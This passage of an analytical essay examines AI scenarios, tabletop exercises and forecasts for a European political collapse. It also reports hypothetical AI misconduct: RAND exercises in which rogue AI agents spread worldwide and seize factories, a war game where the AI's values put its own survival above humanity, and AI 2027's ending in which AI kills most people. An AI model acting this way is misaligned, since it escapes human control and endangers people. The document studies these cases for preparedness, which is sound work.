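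CFG's *AI Preparedness* applies a looser version of this idea to its five futures. Seven staff members rated more than 40 policies for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each future, and CFG kept 20. Those 20 include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers, and preparing tax systems for AI-driven job losses.

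CFG's scoring is closer to organised opinion than to a test, because CFG wrote the futures, took many of the policies from its own earlier research and did all the scoring. It calls the scores indicative. A policy that would help in every future can also be unachievable. CFG counts a unified European capital market among its six most urgent options, but gives it the worst rating for both political feasibility and difficulty.

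### What the writers leave out

CFG built the five futures from nine factors, narrowed down from 25. Treating each factor as either happening or not gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many to write up. Staff removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG thought futures with misuse would be more useful to policymakers; it didn't consider the omitted ones unlikely. This is a sensible way to plan, but the share of bad endings in the set doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

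Outside experts can correct a team's assumptions. CFG first assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict, and added a calmer ending after feedback. But the 20 experts it consulted included other scenario writers, so the team and its reviewers could still have missed the same problems.

A different method is to start in the future and work backwards. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, describe a two-day workshop where 21 experts imagined Europe in 2045. The organisers, from the Brussels think tank CEPS, supplied four uncertainties:

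- whether countries coordinate their AI rules
- whether companies or governments direct research
- whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off
- whether AI replaces workers or helps them

These have two outcomes each, which gives 16 possible worlds. Participants wrote newspaper headlines from 2045 and marked each other's ideas with blue dots for sound logic and red dots for mistakes. They then voted on which outcomes belonged together. They mostly linked company-led research with fast progress and automation, and government-led research with slower progress that helps workers.

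The organisers wanted to avoid a pure dystopia and a pure utopia, so they paired the first world with global coordination and the second with fragmented rules. This improved the discussion, but it also shows how much of a scenario comes from its designers' taste.

On the second day the experts worked backwards from 2045 to identify the policies Europe would need along the way, a method called backcasting. Planners usually backcast from a future they want, but these experts had to find the best policies for one the organisers had assigned. The group assigned fast automation first had to decide whether the EU would still exist as a coherent political body. Some members of the group doubted that democracies could redistribute income as quickly as AI took away jobs. The group proposed many feasible measures, such as tax breaks for retraining, but existing institutions were often least able to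 carry out the measures that seemed most necessary, such as large-scale redistribution.

Planners can use this to see which of their ideas depend on institutions that Europe doesn't have, but it doesn't make the EU any more likely to disappear by 2045.

Single-path stories like AI 2027 and Europe 2031 give up this breadth in return for detail. Their writers have to say what happens next at every point, which exposes gaps that a general plan can hide. The AI Futures Project recommends testing policies this way. According to *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. For example, a story in which the EU uses its Anti-Coercion Instrument against a sudden American cut-off has to explain what happens during the 15 months that the procedure can take. The drawback is that readers see only the path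 the writer chose and can easily forget that others were possible.

### Playing through a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, the participants make the decisions that a scenario writer would otherwise make. RAND runs a series called Infinite Potential, in which players face an imagined AI emergency for two hours without having prepared. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Across the four runs, current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

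RAND told the players that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI acting on its own, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the players looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

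The second half was set a week later, when the attackers turned out to be AI agents that were spreading around the world and taking over factories. The players found they had few tools and didn't know how to switch off the dangerous machines without switching off everything else. One group realised it might not be able to trust its phones. In some runs, players argued about whether to ask citizens to destroy dangerous devices themselves.

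The players were right to worry about attribution. OpenAI was later slow to recognise its own agents in the much smaller attack on Hugging Face.

RAND Europe has run similar exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the ministers' own government had funded, for a wave of cyberattacks. To act against its developer, ministers had to admit a failure and damage a national champion. Then a competing model appeared with the same abilities, published weights and few safeguards, so pressure on the first developer was no longer enough.

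The officials had not agreed on when a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating that instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Their national agencies also had no overview of which critical systems were most exposed. Although FlowGPT is fictional, the officials used their actual knowledge and plans, so an exercise like this can reveal real gaps in planning even if the crisis in it never happens.

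The AI Futures Project's war game covers a longer period and depends more on its assumptions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people played, with roles including the American president, his chief of staff and a single representative for everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the pace that AI 2027 forecasts. A dice roll decided the AI's values, which weren't evil but required it to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

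Luckier dice rolls would have produced a different game. Adler also points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a version that starts in January 2028, when an American company has an AI as good at coding as its best engineers. In both versions, players can learn how they react to very fast progress, but not whether progress will be that fast. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 such games while writing AI 2027, so the game and the story don't confirm each other.

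### Why one game isn't a probability

Suppose a team plays a crisis exercise four times and the government survives each time. If the government fell in half of all possible runs, it would still survive four in a row about 6% of the time. If it fell in a quarter of them, it would survive ten in a row about 6% of the time. More runs help separate what most groups would do from the habits of one group. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants.

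The chance that an AI-driven crisis brings down a government is the chance that the crisis happens multiplied by the chance that the government then falls. Exercises can inform only the second estimate because every run starts after the crisis has begun. Even a thousand runs would not show how likely the crisis is. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal of the exercises as preparedness, not prediction.

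Organisers also influence the result. In a Pentagon war game in 2002, retired general Paul Van Riper sank much of the American fleet with small boats and missiles. The organisers restored the ships and continued the game.

Role-play can still predict people's decisions well. In a 2002 study, Kesten Green used disguised descriptions of six real conflicts. Groups who acted out a conflict predicted the actual decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people who only thought about it, which is about the same as guessing. All six conflicts were between people, so the result may not extend to an AI with unfamiliar aims.

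Patterns that recur over many games therefore deserve some weight. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the developers of Intelligence Rising, another AI war game, found that technology companies generally end up racing each other and often neglect the safety they promise to governments. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop whoever is ahead. However, players may partly be acting out what they have read about AI races, which real leaders may have read too.

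### Why a detailed story feels likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one way the first could happen. Yet the average estimate for the second was more than three times as high, 0.47% against 0.14%.

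This is the conjunction fallacy. Two events together are never more probable than either one alone, but an invasion gives the break a cause, and people find an event with a cause easier to believe. Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reply that people often take "probable" to mean "plausible". People make the mistake less often when asked how many times out of 100 something would happen, so it is useful to ask this about a scenario.

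A scenario with many steps can seem more likely than it is, even to a careful reader. Suppose a scenario needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

An outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it, because other stories can end in the same place. If there were 20 routes to the same outcome, each with a 1% chance, and only one of them could happen, the total risk would be 20%. Showing that each story is far-fetched is therefore not enough reason to ignore the danger.

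Counting routes to an outcome can also push estimates of its probability too high. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that when he had experts work through scenarios, including several for the future of Canada and Quebec, they gave higher probabilities to the futures they had imagined in detail. Their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes ended up adding to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were affected most, probably because they could see how almost anything might happen.

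For example, someone might put the risk of the EU breaking up by 2035 at 5%. After reading separate stories about a debt crisis, a war, an American cut-off and a wave of nationalist victories, the same person might give each a 4% chance of causing the breakup. The total is then 16%, although the stories contained no new evidence. Writing down the probability that the EU survives, and making all the numbers add up to 100%, would expose the mistake.

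### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Scenario planning is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is an improvement for people who are overconfident. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, scenario planning made students less likely to be swayed by how a problem was worded.

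René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum compared how well prepared large companies were for the future in 2008 with how they performed in 2015. The well-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than average. Good managers may be better at both planning and making money, however. The study also covered foresight in general, not just scenarios.

None of these studies shows that using scenarios helps a government cope better with a crisis. To test this, researchers would have to compare governments that had used scenarios with similar ones that hadn't, after both had been through the same kind of emergency. No such comparison exists for an AI-driven crisis.

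### Alarm without repair

An exercise achieves little if nobody fixes the weaknesses it exposes. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British simulation of a flu pandemic. It found that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, but work on most of its 22 recommendations was still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Cygnus also started with the outbreak at its peak, so participants practised coping with mass illness and gave little thought to preventing infections. The European officials who faced FlowGPT could make the same mistake if they prepared only for a wave of cyberattacks.

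A vivid story can also make people act too fast. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about the arrival of AGI. Players who thought the first country to get it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Europe 2031 gives readers a similar sense that time to act is running out. A minister who believed its dates might push for emergency measures with little debate.

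Exercises can also test for this danger. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* points to five exercises organised by Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law institute. In them, 175 Republicans, Democrats and independents tested how well democratic institutions would hold up after an authoritarian candidate won the presidency. A European version could ask judges, opposition politicians and broadcasters what they would do if a government extended an AI emergency for the fourth time.

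Scenario writers could also make their work easier to check by adding forecasts with deadlines. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. It drew 327 forecasts from 67 people, which anyone could compare with the outcome after the deadline. The exact dates in Europe 2031 aren't meant to matter, so if an event doesn't happen on time, readers can't tell whether the story is wrong or only late. They could more easily check a forecast that gave the probability of Washington rationing European access to AI by the end of 2029.

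## How likely is such a collapse?

None of the scenario writers, forecasting platforms or expert panels discussed here gives a probability that an AI-driven crisis will bring down several European democracies and the international order with them. *Europe 2031* comes closest. Juijn and colleagues deny that it is a prediction, but they write in their summary that without a huge political effort now, Europe will end up with "a Union that cannot hold". This forecast is conditional, and they give neither a probability nor a definition of what holding means.

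Forecasts exist for parts of the claim, such as a country leaving NATO or AI taking over AI research. Estimates for the other parts have to come from past cases and arithmetic.

### Counting past breakdowns

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Adding up the EU's members for every year from 1993, when the Maastricht Treaty created the union, to 2025 gives 754 country-years. Hungary, an electoral autocracy since 2018, appears to be the only member whose democracy broke down in that time. Nord and colleagues still classify it as an autocracy for 2025, and classify 17 of the other members as liberal democracies and nine as electoral democracies.

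One breakdown in 754 country-years is about 0.13% a year. Over five years, 27 members add up to 135 country-years, so the chance of at least one breakdown is

1 − (1 − 0.0013)^135 ≈ 16%.

Hungary can't break down again unless it first recovers, but leaving it out hardly changes the result.

This estimate is very uncertain, however, because it rests on a single breakdown. At the usual 95% confidence level, one breakdown in 754 country-years is consistent with a yearly risk between about 0.003% and 0.74%. Over five years, the chance of at least one breakdown could therefore be anywhere from under 0.5% to 63%. If one more member had had a breakdown, the estimate would be 30% instead of 16%. V-Dem also recalculates past scores in every edition, so the number of recorded breakdowns could change.

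The result also depends on which countries are included in the comparison. Worldwide, the number of democracies fell from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, a net loss of about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one breakdown in the EU within five years would be 73%. This estimate is surely too high, because EU members are richer than most democracies and many have been democratic for longer, but nobody knows how far off it is.

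Since 1789, V-Dem has recorded 35 cases in which a country's democracy score fell more in one year than the American score did in 2025. These make up 0.14% of the country-years in its data. At that rate, the chance of such a fall in at least one EU country over five years would be about 17%. But the data include many poor countries and countries at war, and none of the six such falls since 2000 happened in the EU.

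Hungary is also a poor model for an AI emergency. AI played no part in the breakdown of its democracy, which took about eight years and happened before Orbán began ruling by emergency decree. The breakdown may already be over, since *Parliamentary elections in Hungary*, in the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina, describes people far beyond the country celebrating the April 2026 result as a change of regime. The 16% is therefore a rough estimate of the chance of at least one slow takeover from any cause. AI might account for part of that risk or add to it, and there is no way to tell which from past cases.

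No country has given up the euro in about 435 country-years of use, but this doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Even if each country had a 0.7% chance of leaving every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no exits in that many country-years.

### Models built on earlier crises

Researchers have tried to improve on simple counts by studying what unstable countries have in common. The best-known attempt is by the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA has funded since 1994. Its global model, which Jack Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, uses only four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether several neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority.

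One model compared countries shortly before a civil war or a collapse of democracy with countries that stayed stable. It correctly classified about 80% of them two years in advance. Partial democracies with bitter factional politics were by far the most at risk.

That accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because instability is rare. Suppose 3 of 160 countries are about to become unstable and the other 157 will stay stable, and the model correctly classifies 80% of each group. It will flag two or three of the unstable countries and about 31 of the stable ones, so more than nine in ten warnings will be false.

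The model would probably have missed Hungary too. It counts a democracy as having collapsed only if its score falls at least six points on a 21-point scale within three years, and Hungary's fell more slowly.

V-Dem's model, which Richard Morgan, Andreas Beger and Adam Glynn presented in 2019, forecasts smaller changes. It combines several machine-learning models, trained on hundreds of measures, to estimate the chance that a country will drop to a lower regime type within two years. Like the Task Force's model, it is better at ranking countries by risk than at identifying which ones will drop. A change from liberal to electoral democracy is enough to count, so the United States in 2025 would count even though its democracy eroded without breaking down.

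Both models learn from past cases, and no past case involved a country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI. If AI caused a slump and mass protests, a model that tracks those would still eventually show a higher risk. But V-Dem publishes its ratings once a year, in March, so an emergency lasting a few months might be over before it appeared in the data. And if a prime minister used AI to replace officials who might refuse an order, the economic figures might not change at all.

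A low score therefore means that a European country doesn't resemble countries that failed in the past. It is only weak evidence about whether AI creates a new way to fail.

### Forecasts for NATO, the EU and the euro

People can take new causes into account, and forecasting platforms collect their estimates. Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers, while Manifold runs markets in which people bet play money.

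Forecasters are fairly confident that the United States will stay in NATO. On Metaculus' *Will the United States remain a NATO member continuously until January 1, 2029?*, 77 people together gave a 96% chance, but that was in December 2024, before the quarrels over tariffs and Greenland. In September 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the United States withdraw from any of its current mutual defence treaties by 2030?* (2021) was 23%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the second question also covers allies such as Japan and the Philippines and allows another year.

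In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a conflict between Russia and a NATO state by 2027 at 5%, and the chance of a Russian attack on a European member before 2035 at 51%. If the attacked country had a 90% chance of getting serious help, the chance of an attack in which the alliance failed would be about 5%. But the chances of an attack and of help are linked, because Russia is more likely to attack if it expects the allies to stay away.

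Manifold's figures are less reliable. In April 2025, the market *When will a country withdraw from NATO for the first time* put the chance of a withdrawal at 21% by the end of 2028, 21% by the end of 2030, and 28% by the end of 2031. These figures imply no chance of a first withdrawal in 2029 or 2030, then a 7% chance in 2031. The market had only 13 traders, so probably nobody had bothered to correct them. Another small Manifold market, *Will a country leave NATO this year?* (2026), stood at 16% in January 2026.

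A question listed beside Manifold's *A NATO member officially announces intention to leave NATO before 2026* gave a 9% chance that an EU member state would announce by the end of 2025 a referendum on leaving the EU. That deadline has passed, and one referendum would fall far short of several members leaving.

Bond prices give a rough estimate of the risk that the euro will break up. In early December 2026, French ten-year bonds paid about 1.3 percentage points a year more than German ones. If investors expected to lose 40% should France default or bring back the franc, and demanded the extra interest only to cover that loss, the gap would imply a risk of 1.3 / 40, or about 3% a year, which is roughly 15% over five years. Investors' actual estimate is probably lower, because they also want a reward for taking risks. These figures also include the risk of a French default within the euro, which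 would not break up the currency.

None of these figures measures the effect of AI alone. They also get less reliable the further ahead they extend. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, which is as far as *Europe 2031* goes.

### When could AI become powerful enough?

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from experts and from people with strong forecasting records. The typical expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the experienced forecasters. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

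The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress and has moved its forecast dates earlier several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter but that they were more confident in them, partly because they had started to use AI companies' revenue and the speed-up of their programmers as evidence.

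Their November update was much more dramatic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress down. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

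METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be small, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions, because an AI could automate AI research years before it beats the best lawyers and architects. But the forecasters also disagree about how quickly the first would lead to the second. Those who expect AI research to speed itself up think AI will soon be able to do the remaining jobs, whereas others expect slow experiments, scarce chips or messy real-world work to delay it.

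If superhuman AI researchers arrive early, the main effect for Europe is less time to prepare. Their early arrival doesn't imply early collapse, because a system in California would still have to affect European budgets, elections or power grids before any government fell.

### A probability for each speed

appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German paper from 2026 for European decision-makers, attaches probabilities to three possible paths over the next 36 months. It gives 5% to a plateau, in which AI hardly improves and change comes mainly from using existing systems. Progress at the recent pace gets 50%, and accelerated progress, in which AI helps to build better AI, gets 45%.

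The institute assessed four drivers of progress: new model designs, AI agents, automated AI research, and robotics. It combined them by "structured judgment" instead of a formula, and lists events that would make it revise the numbers. Its reasons for the 45% include public statements by the heads of AI companies and the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes. Both claims can help companies attract investors, so they are weaker evidence than independent tests.

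The 5% also looks low by the institute's own reasoning, which is that a plateau would require an outside shock, such as a major safety incident, a geopolitical disruption or a shortage of resources. The stories about Taiwan describe one such shock, which could stop the supply of advanced chips within the three years.

The institute names loss of control, deeper dependence and overloaded institutions as Europe's main risks if progress accelerates. It deliberately gives no probabilities for these effects, so anyone who wants a figure for collapse has to supply their own. The table uses two sets of invented guesses. The overall figure is the sum of each guess multiplied by the probability of its path.

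| | Plateau | Recent pace | Accelerated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI Institute's probability | 5% | 50% | 45% | 100% |
| Chance of collapse, calm guess | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Chance of collapse, alarmed guess | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

Cutting the probability of accelerated progress from 45% to 20%, and adding those 25 points to the probability that progress continues at its recent pace, lowers the alarmed result from 10% to 5.5%. Replacing the alarmed guesses with the calm ones lowers it to 0.6%. The result therefore depends less on AI timelines than on how well European institutions would cope with fast progress, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate.

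Past crises support the lower guesses. Established democracies survived the Depression, the euro survived its debt crisis, and states hit by serious cyberattacks kept governing. A probability of about 1% that several democracies and the alliances around them collapse within three years is easier to defend than 10%. This is a judgement, and someone who expects AI to change what a small group can do to a state has reason to give the historical record less weight.

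### Multiplying steps, adding routes

Most arguments about the size of the risk are really about arithmetic. Sceptics multiply the steps that a particular story needs. Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, describes the story's chain of assumptions, which can be reduced to five:

1. The best models create enormous economic value.
2. European developers can't catch up cheaply.
3. Open-weight models aren't available as a substitute.
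4. Washington uses its control over access to put pressure on Europe.
5. Europe's own leverage, mainly ASML, isn't enough to resist.

If each of the five steps has a 60% chance of happening, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. At 80% each, it is 33%. The answer depends heavily on small differences in probabilities that nobody can measure.

Multiplying the chances of the five steps works only if each figure is the chance that a step happens once the earlier ones have happened. Steps with a common cause tend to happen together or not at all. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each step then has a 60% chance on average, but the chance of all five is about 30%, almost four times the 8% given by multiplying the averages.

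A well-known forecast shows how easily such estimates can go wrong. In August 2015, the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With even odds at each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds in the later stages should have been better than even. Trump's win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, but Silver later admitted he had made mistakes.

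People who worry more tend to combine the chances of several possible causes. An American cut-off, a debt crisis, a cyberattack and a domestic seizure of power could each cause a breakdown. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of a breakdown from at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

This total is smaller if the routes share a cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance of very fast AI progress, which would give each route a 20% chance of happening, and that none would happen without it. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 15%. If the four routes always happened together, that chance would be 5%.

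| | Independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 60%, all happen | 8% | 30% |
| Four routes at 5%, at least one happens | 19% | 15% |
| Four routes at 5%, two or more happen | 1.4% | 4.5% |

The last row matters most for a European collapse. A state can usually cope with either a debt crisis or a cyberattack, but might not cope with both in the same month. The common cause makes such a double crisis three times as likely, although it also makes a quiet decade slightly more likely. The base-rate calculation for EU democracies also ignores common causes, because it treats the 27 countries as separate even though they share suppliers, a market and, in most cases, a currency.

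### Grading AI 2027

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones are useful "even if a particular one is unlikely". The scenario's overall timing was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo, when writing began, so he thought events were about as likely to move more slowly as to move faster.

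In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
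| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The headline number depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about compute, so the team averaged by category to stop compute from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%. Progress on one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, was slightly ahead of the central path in the team's model but a third slower than the graph published with the story showed. That graph contained an error. The team admits that some of the correct descriptive predictions were easy because they were already true when the story came out.

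The lowest marks were for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a defender of the grading explains that this was mostly because the team had changed its mind about the starting level, and that AI companies' revenue had since moved further ahead of what *AI 2027* predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, assessments of *AI 2027* shifted from too fast to too slow, though the first covered many measures and the second only one.

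Other forecasters made errors in both directions. Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores. It adds that people who expect human-level AI later don't necessarily predict low scores, because some of them doubt that test results show much about progress towards it.

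These grades concern technology and money. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI systems kill most people in 2030, and no result from 2025 shows how likely that is. An accurate revenue forecast also gives little evidence of how governments behave in an emergency.

### Grading Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* has had much less time to be proved right or wrong. Its best prediction so far is that the United States would impose restrictions like those in the American order of June 2026. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) pointed out that the order came within days of the scenario's publication, whereas the story has such restrictions starting only in 2029.

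The story was right that Washington would be willing to cut off allies, but wrong about the timing by almost three years. Washington also cited a security risk and shut out all foreigners, whereas in the story it rationed scarce computing capacity by country.

The less likely the order would have been otherwise, the more it should raise anyone's estimate. Suppose a reader gave the story's main chain of events an 8% chance, and thought such an order was two and a half times as likely if those events were under way as if they were not. The odds would rise from 8:92 to 20:92, making the new estimate about 18%. If the order was just as likely in a world where Washington was only worried about hackers, the estimate should stay at 8%. The US has made no demand on Europe, which is a reason to raise the estimate less.

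Most of the story's other dated events are still to come. In the story, a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model in June 2027 that can hack as well as Claude Mythos. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, as AISI measured in mid-2026, such a model will probably arrive sooner. A wave of ransomware against public services that use only European software would be a better test of the story, because its argument for American defences depends on such a wave.
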